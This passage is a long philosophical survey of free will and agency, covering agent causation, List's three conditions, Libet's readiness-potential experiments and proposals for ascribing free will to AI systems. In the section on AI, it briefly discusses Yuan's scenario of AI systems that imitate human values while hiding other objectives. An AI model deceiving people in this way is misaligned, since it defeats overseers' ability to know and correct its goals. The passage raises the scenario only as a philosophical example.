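He thinks philosophers of action have neglected the option in the last row. It is attractive because the woman's intention is a state of hers, not an independent cause as each of Bennett's marksmen was. But it will disappoint Chisholm's followers. They want her causing to be basic, and on this option she could be a cause alongside her intention simply because her intention is a cause. Himmelreich says he is leaving aside the dispute about what is basic.

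Himmelreich also uses List and Menzies's test for difference-making to sketch an argument that the agent, rather than her intention, is the cause. Just as the intention excludes the exact pattern of neurons as a cause, the woman herself might exclude the intention, if she would have taken the cup even with a somewhat different intention. But her mere presence is too general to be the cause, since she is equally present when she wants coffee and leaves the cup alone. Himmelreich therefore takes the cause to be the agent at the time of acting, understood as a bundle of all the properties she has then. But this bundle includes her height and her mood, and she would have reached for the cup without some of those properties. Her intention still seems to match the reach better than either the bundle or her mere presence does.

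### Agents in a physical world

If the woman causes an event in her brain that nothing earlier determines, her action may break causal closure. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the event would either depart from them or conform to them by chance, and Pereboom thinks it would be an incredible coincidence if millions of free choices all happened to conform.

He argues that laws of chance make no difference. If the physical part of each action in a large class has a 32% chance of occurring, we should expect about 320 of these actions to happen in a thousand cases, and almost certainly between about 275 and 365. If the agents, and not the chances, settle what happens, there is no reason why their choices should fall in that range, and it would be a coincidence if they kept doing so.

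Defenders of agent causation have two replies. O'Connor can say that organised matter has new powers, so we should not expect the laws for simpler systems to give the right chances for brains. Emergentists make the same claim, and it has the same lack of evidence here. Defenders can also say that agents are themselves subject to laws of chance, and Clarke thinks nobody has given a good argument that they could not be. If the woman's reasons give her a 32% tendency to choose coffee, it is no coincidence that she chooses it about a third of the time. But then her choices follow the same pattern as they would if her reasons had caused them by chance, and no experiment could tell the two apart.

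In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell try to make the idea less mysterious. They argue that a whole organism can be a cause, and that biologists miss this when they credit everything to its mechanisms or molecules. They list eight features that together make a system an agent. It uses energy to keep itself going, persists through changes of material, is active without an outside push, and works as an integrated whole. Its smallest parts do not fully determine what happens, many arrangements of those parts would work equally well, its past has shaped how it responds, and things can go well or badly for it. Each feature comes in degrees, so a bacterium might have them to a much lesser degree than a person.

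This gives good reasons to credit a woman with her reach in a way that we don't credit a wrecking ball with knocking down a wall. The theory differs from Reid's, though. Potter and Mitchell explain the organism's power by its history and how its parts work together, and someone who thinks a person is just a set of connected events can accept nearly all of this explanation. They do say that indeterminacy at the level of molecules leaves room for the organism's organisation to matter. But if the laws already fix the chances for every molecule, the organisation either produces those same chances or changes them, which brings back Pereboom's dilemma.

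Pereboom doubts that people have the free will that libertarians want, but he is open to another kind of agent causation, which Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have defended. On this view, the woman causes her reach as a lasting thing, and her causing it does not consist in events causing it. But earlier events and the laws of nature determine that she will cause it. Her action therefore always conforms to the laws of physics, and she still has a part in her own decision.

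Such a woman would be an irreducible cause but not a first cause, which Chisholm called a "prime mover unmoved". Reid would have denied that she had the power to take the tea, since he held that such a power includes the power to leave it. He would have considered her an instrument, like the magnet, and placed the real cause of her reach earlier in the chain of causes.

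## If the parts follow fixed rules, can the whole still choose?

Determinism is a worry whether or not Reid's theory of causes is right. If the distant past and the laws of nature fix what every particle in the woman's body does this afternoon, they also fix where her hand goes and what she decides, which seems to leave her nothing to choose.

### The hand and its fingers

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this worry in his 2008 essay *Thou Art Physics*. He thinks it comes from a picture people have in mind without noticing, in which "Me" and "Physics" are separate causes, each with an arrow pointing to the future. In that picture, if physics settles the future, "Me" has nothing left to do. Yudkowsky redraws it with "Me" inside "Physics".

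When a hand picks up a cup, nobody seriously asks whether the hand did it or merely the fingers, thumb and palm, because we can see that these make up the hand. The same question about a person and her atoms seems deep because there are so many levels of organisation in between that nobody can picture the atoms making up the person. Yudkowsky suggests starting one level below the person, with her desires, plans and actions. These are parts of her, so it is clearly a mistake to say that they determine the future and she doesn't. He thinks that similar relations hold all the way down to the particles.

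He also argues that control depends on order. The woman can plan to have tea only if her thoughts follow one another in some regular way, her hand does what she intends, and the tin stays where she left it. He calls his position "Requiredism" because he thinks choice and responsibility require determinism, or at least patches of it. This is slightly too strong, because control needs only a reliable world, which can contain some chance. The device that found the tea in the dark rarely failed, even though its detectors often erred at random.

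The comparison with the hand is a good answer to anyone who treats the woman and her particles as rival causes of her choice. But under determinism her choice also follows from the distant past, and the world of 1900 is not part of her the way a finger is part of a hand. Yudkowsky can reply that the past led to the cup in her hand only through her. He writes that the physics that determines people's choices includes weighing decisions, being tempted and trying to do better. If she had decided on coffee, she would now be holding coffee.

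This still doesn't show that she could have chosen coffee. It also doesn't explain where she got her liking for tea, her patience, her habits and everything else she decides with. If an author has to be the ultimate source of her own character, being part of the physical world does not make her one.

### Three conditions

Christian List, who with Peter Menzies argued that the woman's intention can be the cause of her reach when its neural basis is not, thinks that she could have decided on coffee even if physics is deterministic. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, holds that someone has free will if and only if she meets three conditions:

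- Goal-directed agency: she acts on goals and beliefs.
- Alternative possibilities: more than one action is open to her.
- Causal control: her intentions make the difference to what she does.

List thinks that agency, options and control are facts about persons, so we should look to the sciences that study persons to find out whether they exist. He agrees with sceptics that none of the three is part of physics. But unemployment isn't part of quantum mechanics either, and nobody concludes from this that unemployment doesn't exist.

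List compares two taxi rides, one to Victoria Station and one to King's Cross. A physical account would have to describe an enormous number of events in two brains and two cars, and it would hardly reveal what the journeys had in common. It is much simpler to say that each driver understood where the passenger wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. This is Dennett's intentional stance, but List adds that such explanations assume that people have options. An economist who explains why a shopper bought one thing assumes that she could have bought another, and that she compared the two and chose between them.

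List concludes that if our best explanations of human behaviour require agency, options and control, and these don't conflict with the rest of science, we have good reason, for now, to believe in them. Physicists believe in electrons on similar grounds. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, options seem to conflict with them, so he has to show that determinism can hold at one level of description and fail at another.

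### Two microscopic states and one state of mind

A toy example illustrates his point. Suppose a single whole number from 0 to 99 gives the state of every particle in the woman and her kitchen. The only law of nature is that the number doubles every minute, and if the result is 100 or more, it drops by 100. Each number therefore has exactly one successor, and nothing happens by chance.

A psychologist cannot see the number and describes only the woman. She reaches for tea when the number is below 40, is undecided when it is from 40 to 59, and reaches for coffee when it is 60 or more.

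| Number at four o'clock | Her state of mind | Number a minute later | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Undecided | 94 | Reaches for coffee |
| 52 | Undecided | 4 | Reaches for tea |

Her state of mind at four o'clock, including her wishes and doubts, is the same in both rows. The numbers from 40 to 49 all lead to coffee, and those from 50 to 59 all lead to tea, so being undecided leaves both open. The woman's history branches even though the sequence of numbers never does. List calls this "agential indeterminism". It is consistent with supervenience, since her state of mind never differs unless the number does.

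The reverse can also happen, since a cup of tea would still cool predictably even if its molecules moved partly by chance. So List thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the world is deterministic without saying at which level.

### Is this only missing detail?

The obvious objection is that anyone who knew the number would know what the woman was about to do. "Undecided" leaves two drinks open only because it omits that information. In the same way, people who haven't opened a sealed envelope are uncertain about the letter inside, but its contents are already fixed.

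List replies that this merely repeats his concession that the number fixes the outcome. Indeterminism at the level of persons means that the woman's state *as a person* does not fix what she does next, which is true in the toy case. He also thinks it would be a double standard to accept what biologists say is possible but attribute the options in the human sciences to ignorance. Economists distinguish the options a shopper has from the ones she notices, so they don't regard options as something she merely imagines.

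List's most ambitious reply is that there may be no bottom level. He and Marcus Pivato proved that an endless series of levels is logically possible, with determinism at every even-numbered level and indeterminism at every odd-numbered one. In such a world, nobody could say that things were "really" fixed or "really" open. Block made a similar point about causal power draining away. But List's example is hypothetical, and a critic who thinks our world has a lowest level can set it aside.

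List is right that the state of mind of the woman in the toy example doesn't determine her choice. But a tossed coin also has a branching history if we describe it only as "in the air", and nobody thinks coins have options. List can reply that a coin has no goals or intentions, and he also says that having options is a different kind of indeterminism from chance.

Ordinary talk about abilities supports him here. The owner of a parked car may say that it can do a hundred miles an hour without doubting that it will stay in the garage tonight. Similarly, we can say that the woman could have made coffee because she had some, knew how to make it, and would have done so if she had chosen to. Many compatibilists mean something like this by "could have done otherwise". List makes a stronger claim, that making coffee was possible given her actual state of mind.

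This exposes him to a dilemma that the philosopher Gregg Caruso set out in a published debate, *Free Will* by List, Caruso and Clark (2020). In the toy case, nothing about the woman as a person explains why she took coffee when the number was 47, because she would have had the same wishes and doubts at 52. Her choice therefore seems to be luck and not something she settled herself, which is Pereboom's complaint about event-causal libertarians. Now suppose instead that she firmly prefers tea, and that only the numbers from 50 to 59 go with that preference. Her preference explains her choice, but all of those numbers lead to tea, so her history no longer branches.

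Caruso gives Martin Luther as an example of a person whose mind is made up. In 1521 Luther refused to renounce his criticisms of the Church and reportedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." If his character left him only one course, he was not free under List's conditions.

List answers that having an option is not the same as having some chance of taking it. He almost never drinks alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he could still order wine each time. Luther could have recanted too, though not without abandoning his values. This seems right, but "could" here refers to a general ability, as when we say that a parked car can do a hundred miles an hour. In the toy case, coffee is possible only if some number that fits the woman's state of mind leads to it. List needs branching to show that physics leaves room for options, and he needs the more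 ordinary sense to explain why predictable people have them. It isn't clear that one notion of possibility can serve both purposes.

The social psychologist Cory Clark, also in the debate, doubts that social scientists need to assume people have options. They explain a choice of tea by genes, upbringing, the time of day and the price, and treat whatever is left over as noise. List replies that explaining a choice by someone's reasons makes no sense if she could only ever have done one thing. He accepts that free will of the kind he defends would be refuted if the best theories of human psychology became deterministic.

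### Where a character comes from

Caruso accepts List's claims that people pursue goals, that their intentions sometimes have effects, and that in some sense they make choices. But he denies that anyone truly deserves praise or blame. He imagines neuroscientists using a device in Elizabeth's brain to give her the desires, beliefs and intentions that lead her to steal a library book. She does what she wants and approves of it, but she hardly seems to blame. Caruso argues that if determinism is true, we are all like Elizabeth, because factors we never controlled gave us our desires.

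Elizabeth's case differs in at least one way, because her controllers can overrule any second thoughts she has, while a woman who has come back with coffee too often can decide to look twice next time. Caruso would say that the woman's ability to learn from mistakes also came from genes, parents and circumstances. He quotes the philosopher Neil Levy: "We cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck."

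List discusses a bank robber who had a hard childhood and fell in with a rough crowd. The sceptic seems to assume that nobody is responsible for an action unless he is also responsible for the states of mind that led to it. Those states came from earlier ones, and so on back to infancy, so hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. List thinks this principle is too strict. A judge can blame the robber less because of his childhood and still hold that he robbed the bank freely.

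This doesn't refute Caruso, who accepts that nobody is responsible in the sense he means. But we can ask whether someone is the author of a decision without asking whether she is the author of her whole self. No one could be the author of her whole self, because she would have to exist and have preferences before she could choose what to be like. The same is true of a soul without parts, which would have to start either with a character it hadn't chosen or with none.

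### Sapolsky and Mitchell

The neuroscientists Robert Sapolsky and Kevin Mitchell published books on free will in 2023 and reached opposite conclusions. In the Los Angeles Review of Books interview *Everything Is Embedded in What Came Before*, Sapolsky says he explains an action by looking at what happened in the brain a second before, in the surroundings a minute before, and in the person's hormones hours before. Then he goes back to the womb, and to the culture the person's ancestors were inventing a thousand years ago.

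In *Determined*, Sapolsky imagines a graduation ceremony where someone is emptying the bins. He argues that if a graduate and the rubbish collector had swapped genes, wombs and childhoods, they would also have swapped places. He concludes that we are "nothing more or less than the cumulative biological and environmental luck" that made us. To prove him wrong, he says, someone would have to find a neuron whose activity did not depend on its past.

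In a review of *Determined*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that a neuron like that would fire at random, which wouldn't help free will. Fischer, a compatibilist, also complains that Sapolsky assumes free will requires indeterminism and gives no argument against compatibilists.

Sapolsky's other main argument is historical. People stopped blaming epileptics for their seizures when they learned the causes, so he thinks we should stop blaming anyone as we learn the causes of everything else people do. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. Many conditions excuse people because they interfere with the ability to reason about what to do, but it doesn't follow that every cause of behaviour does. The jogged elbow and the wish for tea both have causes, but only the wish works through the woman's reasons.

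In *Free Agents*, Mitchell begins with single-celled organisms that started to "do things, for reasons". A hydra, a small freshwater animal without a brain, moves towards light and regulates what it eats, and some worms can learn. Humans can also think about their own thinking, and Mitchell says this gives them free will, which he defines as "the capacity for conscious, rational control of our actions". He does not believe physics fixes everything in advance, and he and Potter list low-level indeterminacy as one of eight marks of an agent.

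Emily Cataneo reviewed Sapolsky's and Mitchell's books together in Undark (2023) and found Sapolsky more persuasive. Mitchell says that some people have more free will than others, and Cataneo asks whether people really have free will if they have no say in how much they have. They can if free will is a capacity, just as a swimmer can swim even though she chose neither her lungs nor the parents who taught her. It is much less obvious whether she deserves a medal for it. Sapolsky and Mitchell agree that genes, development and circumstances shape people. They disagree mostly about whether control that we did not give ourselves is enough for free will.

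Most philosophers are closer to Fischer than to either of them. Bourget and Chalmers (2020), in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked English-speaking philosophers around the world for their views on a hundred questions. According to PhilPapers' *Free will* (2020), which gives the results for this one, 1,758 responded:

| View | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59% |
| Libertarianism | 19% |
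| No free will | 11% |

The rest gave other answers, such as being undecided. Libertarians would agree with Sapolsky that determinism rules out free will, but the majority would not. List's view, which he calls "compatibilist libertarianism", doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Like libertarians, he thinks that free will requires an open future, but he also thinks that the future can be open in this sense even if physics is deterministic.

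### Computers

A computer is the clearest example of a whole whose parts follow fixed rules. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies the same three conditions to artificial systems and argues that a deterministic program doesn't rule out free will, for the same reason that deterministic neurons don't. If a system did have free will, that free will would belong to the whole system, not to its chips.

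This could make free will too easy to have. We could describe a chess computer as choosing, because it compares the legal moves and picks the one that scores best. List points out that we could describe it just as well as a rule that leads from each position on the board to the next. He would credit a system with free will only if describing it as a chooser explains it clearly better than leaving choice out. The chess computer and the thermostat fail this test, and so would the device that finds the tea. A person passes, and a sufficiently complex AI system might, though List does not try to settle whether any existing one does.

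List regards the usefulness of explaining a system by its goals and beliefs as evidence that it has free will, not as what free will is, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This evidence could mislead us if, for example, an engineer found a simple rule behind a system that had seemed to need such an explanation. List would then have to say that we had been wrong to think the system had free will.

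Martela (2025) goes further in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, arguing that some AI agents already have "functional free will". According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft using a large language model, and an imaginary killer drone called Spitenik, and found that both meet List's conditions. List objects to the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will, and he thinks there is only one kind.

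*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique by two philosophers of science in Tehran, argues that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal flexibly without supervision. They say free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. They think this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, which current systems lack. In their view, a goal that a developer wrote into a program is not the program's own, however cleverly the program pursues it.

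The point about revising goals is a good one, and it would separate the woman from many machines. The evidence about emotions is weaker because it comes partly from experiments on when ordinary people attribute free will to robots, and people could be mistaken. The origin of a goal can't settle the matter alone, because people did not choose their first goals either.

The two philosophers also fear that companies will escape blame by saying that the system decided. Martela does think that moral responsibility may move from developers to AI agents, although he says that free will is not enough for it. List also regards free will as only one requirement, along with a capacity for moral thought. Even if a system did bear some responsibility, its makers need not bear any less, just as an employer can be to blame for what an employee freely does.

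In his essay *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* (*Noema*, 2026), Albert Yuan says we can't intervene in the world without any prior cause. He thinks people confuse this with the separate question of whether we can live lives for which we are responsible. He thinks we can, because our reasoning and values are part of what causes our actions. He accepts Frankfurt's view that someone acts freely when she endorses the desire that moves her.

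Yuan then considers AI systems that learn to imitate human values while pursuing other objectives. He compares them to philosophers' zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but have no inner life, because they show the outward signs of free will without having it. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a system that hides its objective must have one, so its deception would be evidence of agency under List's conditions. Yuan's own test is stricter. It also requires the system to reflect on its objective and endorse it, and successful deception doesn't show that the system does this.

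## Do experiments show that the brain decides and the person does not?

Sceptics about free will often cite an experiment as well as the laws of nature. In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues reported that the brain begins to prepare a voluntary movement before the person feels any urge to make it. Many readers concluded that our intentions come too late to cause what we do. If they are right, the woman's intention to reach for her cup does not cause her to reach, whether or not the past had settled that she would.

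### Libet's clock

Shortly before people move voluntarily, the voltage over the motor areas of the brain slowly becomes more negative. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered this build-up, called the readiness potential, in the 1960s. It is hard to see in the recording of a single movement. As *From Freedom From to Freedom To* explains, researchers record many movements, line up the recordings at the moment of movement, and average them.

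Libet's five participants watched a spot of light moving round a clock face. According to *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, each circuit took 2.56 seconds. They flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* adds that their instructions were to move abruptly and capriciously, at no set time. After each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of the urge to move. *Volition and the Brain* gives these averages:

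| Event | Time before the movement |
|---|---|
| The readiness potential begins | 635 ms (range 1,200 to 225) |
| The participant first feels the urge | About 200 ms |
| The movement begins | 0 ms |

Other summaries differ a little. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, put the start of the potential at about 550 ms, so that it precedes the urge by 350 ms. In a passage that *The biological function of consciousness* quotes, Libet and his colleagues conclude that "the brain evidently 'decides'" to start the act, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of any decision. Their reasoning was roughly this:

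1. The readiness potential is the start of the process that produces the movement.
2. The urge to move comes about a third of a second later.
3. A cause cannot come after its effect.
4. So the conscious urge did not start the process.

Even if all this is right, the urge may still have helped to cause the movement. It came about 200 ms before the movement, so it could be a later cause in the same sequence, just as a burning fuse sets off a firework after someone lights it. The exclusion principle allows this.

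Libet himself thought that those last 200 ms gave people time to veto the movement. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues tested something like this by having a computer show a stop signal when it detected a readiness potential. People could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the signal came more than about 200 ms before the movement would have started.

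The reported time of the urge is also doubtful. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep shortly after people pressed a button, so that the press seemed to have happened later than it did. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press, although they had already decided before it sounded. They seem to have worked out when they had decided partly from when the press seemed to happen. Libet had reason to expect this. *Decoding time from space* describes his earlier argument that we become conscious of a touch about half a second after it happens but experience it as having happened at the time.

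*The performance of mind*, published in January 2026, makes a simpler objection. Libet's participants consciously decided to move a finger when they agreed to do what he asked, before any readiness potential began. Only their awareness of exactly when they would move came later. Suppose the woman decides to have a sip of tea while she listens to a long phone call. If her brain starts to lift the cup a third of a second before she notices, it is carrying out her decision.

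### Noise that reaches a threshold

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene challenged the assumption that the readiness potential marks the start of anything. They modelled the decision to move now as a quantity that must reach a threshold, as in the drift-diffusion model of the monkeys' choices. Where the monkeys had moving dots to judge, Libet's participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another. So the model consists of a weak, steady push towards moving, a leak that drains the quantity away, and random noise:

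change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*) × time step + noise

Here *x* is the current level, *I* is the push and *k* is the rate of leakage. Suppose the push adds 1 unit a second and half the current level leaks away each second. The level then settles at 2, where the leak equals the push. If the threshold is 3, nothing happens until noise carries the level over it.

This model produces a readiness potential when we average many movements, because lining up the recordings at the moment of movement selects the occasions when the noise had just drifted upwards. Similarly, if we averaged the temperatures leading up to every day on which it first passed thirty degrees, the curve would climb smoothly towards thirty. But nothing at the start of that climb determined that the temperature would reach thirty.

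On this view, the brain commits to moving only when the level crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts this about 150 ms before the movement, close to when Libet's participants reported their urge. Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, call this the "late-decision" account and Libet's the "early-decision" account, and say the debate is still going on.

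Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with clicks at random times. Participants waited to press a button whenever they liked, but had to press at once if they heard a click. If the level is always drifting, people should respond faster to clicks that arrive when it is high. The researchers found a slow negative drift, much like a readiness potential, before the clicks that people answered fastest. People could not have been deciding to respond to these clicks during the drift, because the clicks hadn't sounded yet. *Free Will and Neuroscience* treats this result as the model's main support.

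Later studies complicate the model without clearly refuting it. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the purely random noise with noise in which each moment resembles the one before, as it does in real brains, and confirmed two new predictions. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a tedious wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial as an action approached, especially when people chose for themselves. The model reproduced this only if its noise shrank before a self-initiated action, which looks more like some kind of preparation than mere drift.

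The experiment in *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement*, from January 2026, also suggests preparation. Twenty-eight people bent their elbows whenever they chose, with different loads and at different speeds. The readiness potential was larger when the load was heavier, which random drift alone does not predict. A heavier load could raise the threshold, so that the level has further to climb, but that adds an assumption to the original model.

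In the experiment most relevant to authorship, published in 2019, Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity would get $1,000, and in others both charities would benefit equally whatever the person chose. A readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, as in Libet's experiment, but not before the choices that mattered. So even if Libet was right about finger movements, we can't assume his conclusion applies to decisions that people make for reasons.

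### What the timing could show about authorship

Suppose the early-decision account is correct, and the woman's brain has begun to produce her reach half a second before she feels like reaching. This would count against Descartes's view that the soul starts the process, and against the view that a person makes a decision only at the moment she becomes aware of it. But if deciding happens in a brain, it takes time, and she may become aware of it only when it is well under way. The early activity could then be the beginning of her deciding. To conclude that her brain decided *instead* of her, we would have to assume that she is something other than the living body whose brain it is.

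The late-decision account removes the early decision and gives noise a role, but in Libet's task noise determines only the timing of the finger movement, and nothing depended on that timing. A person with no reason to prefer one moment still needs some way to pick one, and random drift is good enough. It would be much more worrying if noise determined whether the woman kept a promise, but the experiment on charities gives some reason to think that such decisions work differently.

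*Free Will and Neuroscience* reports a related criticism from the philosophers Alfred Mele and Peter Hacker and the neurologist Parashkev Nachev. They argue that laboratory researchers don't measure what we want to know when we ask, for example, whether a violent man could have done otherwise.

Researchers can predict choices earlier from brain scans than from the readiness potential. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, Haynes and colleagues predicted which of two buttons people would press from brain activity several seconds before the participants said they had decided. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may show only that people were already leaning one way. A friend who knows that a woman likes tea can predict her choice of drink better than that, and nobody thinks this makes the choice any less hers.

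### Urges from an electrode

Measuring brain activity shows only what accompanies a decision. Surgeons can also cause activity directly by applying current to an awake patient's brain, usually to find out which tissue they must not remove. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by stimulating the motor cortex. The patients typically told him that he, not they, had caused the movement.

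Itzhak Fried and his colleagues reported a different effect in 1991. They had placed grids of electrodes on the brains of 13 patients with severe epilepsy, over the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. At some sites a weak current gave the patient an urge to move a particular part of the body, or a feeling that it was about to move. A stronger current at the same site sometimes produced the movement itself.

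In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated two other areas in seven patients during awake brain surgery. In three patients they stimulated the lower part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. The patients felt a strong wish to move a hand, arm or foot when the right side was stimulated, and to move their lips or speak when the left side was. With more current they believed they had done so, though their muscles showed no activity. In the other four patients the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward. These patients' mouths or limbs moved, but they firmly denied having moved.

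| Where the current went | What the patient experienced | Did the body move? |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | A movement that the surgeon caused | Yes |
| Supplementary motor area | At some sites, an urge to move | Sometimes, with more current |
| Parietal cortex, weaker current | A wish to move | No |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current | A belief in having moved | No |
| Premotor cortex | No awareness of moving | Yes |

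These results come from small groups of patients who needed brain surgery, and current can spread beyond where the surgeon applies it. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting to move, moving and knowing that one has moved are a single event. Each can occur without the others, as we would expect if different parts of the brain contribute to them.

The studies don't show that we never cause our own actions, just as making someone see a flash of light with an electrode doesn't show that people never see real lights. They do show that feeling an urge is not enough for authorship. If a patient's hand moves because Fried's electrode gave her an urge, the cause is inside her and feels like her own wish, yet we would hesitate to say that she decided to move. On Wallace's account of agency, this is because the current produced the urge, and nothing she believed or cared about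 played any part. By contrast, when the woman wants tea, her thirst, her memory of the pale tin and her plans for the afternoon can all affect whether she reaches for it.

People can also be wrong about what they have done. Some of Desmurget's patients believed they had moved when they had not, and others moved without realizing it. A sincere report that "I did it" is therefore good evidence of authorship but not proof.

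### A brain without a decider

Tom James, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, argues that decisions do not cause actions. His article appeared as a preprint, *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), and then in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. It is an argument about how to interpret existing experiments and brain scans. James did no new ones for it, as Nield (2026) points out in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*, one of the reports that brought the article to a wide public in September 2026.

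James argues against what he calls the "sandwich" model, on which the brain first senses, then thinks, then acts. He says that sensing and acting have their own mechanisms in the brain, but that neuroscientists have found none for the thinking in between. He thinks they have looked for one partly because their experiments show people something and then ask for a response. In ordinary life people also act to sense. Someone reading a menu makes dozens of eye movements before pointing to a dish, and adjusts her posture while she points. James counts these movements as choices too, though nobody deliberates about them.

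He then argues that decisions could not cause actions even in principle. An object's centre of gravity isn't a further physical part of it. We can shift the centre of gravity by moving a part of the object, but we can't move the object by first shifting its centre of gravity. James thinks a decision is similarly abstract, a description of what the neurons are doing. In his view, the neurons cause both the decision and the action, which is why the two occur together. He thinks only a dualist should make the mistake of saying that the decision caused the action. He compares this to saying that a university brought in the police to deal with a protest, when its president did.

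This is close to Kim's exclusion argument, with epiphenomenalism as the conclusion. But the comparison with a centre of gravity doesn't support the claim that the decision is an effect of the neurons. As Craver and Bechtel argued, an effect has to be distinct from its cause, and a description of some neurons at work isn't a second thing that they produce. If the woman's decision is her neurons working in a certain way, then the decision moves her hand, because the neurons do. Most physicalists would reject James's premise that decisions are not physical.

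Centres of gravity also explain events. A van may tip over on a bend because its centre of gravity is too high, and it would have tipped over with any other arrangement of the load that left the centre that high. List and Menzies relied on this kind of fact when they called an intention the cause of a reach. The university is similar. Its president phoned the police, but she could send them to the campus only because she held an office there, and she might not have called at all if the university had had a different policy on protests.

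James is more persuasive about the decider. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he rejects a central controller in the brain because it would be a homunculus and would start the familiar regress. He also describes a robot with a few simple modules for sensing and moving. It follows walls, seemingly on purpose, although no part of it contains a plan to do so.

But a person may decide even if no part of the brain is a decider. James says much the same. Asked whether decisions exist, he answers, "Of course they do," and adds that the brain produces behaviour that we describe well in that way. But he denies that there is a separate process of deciding, and Collins's clock has no separate part for timekeeping either.

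The robot is a worse model of the woman because it would keep following the wall even if someone told it that the wall led nowhere, whereas she would put the tin back if someone told her it was empty. James also limits his argument to the simple choices that laboratories study. He sets aside long stretches of reasoning and problem-solving, where people most want to know who the author of a decision is.

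### Verschure's six capacities

Paul Verschure, a psychobiologist at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, thinks that free will is real and that researchers can measure it. He published two papers on this in November 2026. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, complains that law and morality take agents for granted while much of science explains them away. He wants to replace the question of whether we have free will with a list of capacities that a responsible agent needs. RUVID's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) illustrates the list with someone who finds a lost wallet while running to work:

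- Active decoupling: she can think about what is not in front of her, such as the owner discovering the loss.
- Endogenous drive: her own needs and goals move her, including her wish not to be late.
- Leeway: she can come up with several things to do, such as looking for the owner, going to the police or posting a notice.
- Normative self-governance: she can work out what others expect of her and hold back from what they would condemn.
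- Diachronic integrity: her choice connects with commitments she has kept over time, such as being honest.
- Experiential ownership: she experiences the decision as hers.

Verschure (2026) credits Frankfurt, Watson, Bratman and other philosophers with discovering most of these capacities. His own contribution, in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, is to suggest how they might work together. He describes a cycle in which an agent generates possible courses of action, compares them, picks one and checks whether it is confident and committed enough to go ahead. If not, it generates more. On this account, an action is free to the degree that the agent committed to it through its own cycle.

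Verschure thinks this account predicts Libet's result, because the automatic lower layers of the system handle flexing a finger for no reason, and the conscious urge echoes their activity. In his view, the readiness potential occurs as the brain loads a movement it has prepared but not yet released, though he notes that both the model of Schurger and colleagues and its rivals remain in dispute. Conscious thought comes too late to trigger such a movement, but he thinks it assesses what the agent has done or is about to do, and so shapes what she does later.

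He also criticises the threshold models for explaining only how a brain selects among options an experimenter has supplied. This is a fair point about the monkeys, which had only two directions to choose from, whereas the person with the wallet has to think of the police station herself.

Verschure proposes a set of trials, called ESRA, that could test people, animals or machines for the six capacities. A tester would interfere with the mechanism behind a capacity and check that the right internal change comes before the change in behaviour, whereas Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a system behaves like a person. For example, if someone secretly drives the system's movements, its sense of owning them should weaken. A system that kept treating the movements as its own would fail, and Verschure calls such a system a "puppet". Desmurget's patients suggest that the sense of ownership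 can go wrong in people too, at least while a surgeon is applying current. A system must pass on each of the six capacities separately.

ESRA is so far a proposal, and testers would have to identify the relevant internal states before they could interfere with them, which will be hard in a brain. If they succeeded and the woman passed, they would have shown that her actions come from her own needs, options and commitments. But Caruso could accept every score and reply that she did not choose those needs. Pereboom could ask who settles the matter when two options are equally attractive, since Verschure wants the generation of options to be deterministic. The test measures control much as an event-causal theorist understands it, so we can't use it to determine whether authorship requires something more.

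### What people think when they hear about neurons

Some philosophers have tried to find out what more, if anything, ordinary people think free will requires. A review for the John Templeton Foundation (2020) links free will to responsibility, describing a free agent as one with the kind of control that makes praise, blame and punishment appropriate. Experimenters therefore usually ask people about both free will and responsibility.

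Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran (2007) suspected that people find neural explanations of decisions more threatening than determinism. Participants read about a world in which earlier events, going back to before a person was born, completely cause every decision that person makes. In one version, neuroscientists say that the immediate causes are chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain. In the other, psychologists say that they are the person's thoughts, desires and plans. Some participants read about human beings and others about the inhabitants of an imaginary planet called Erta.

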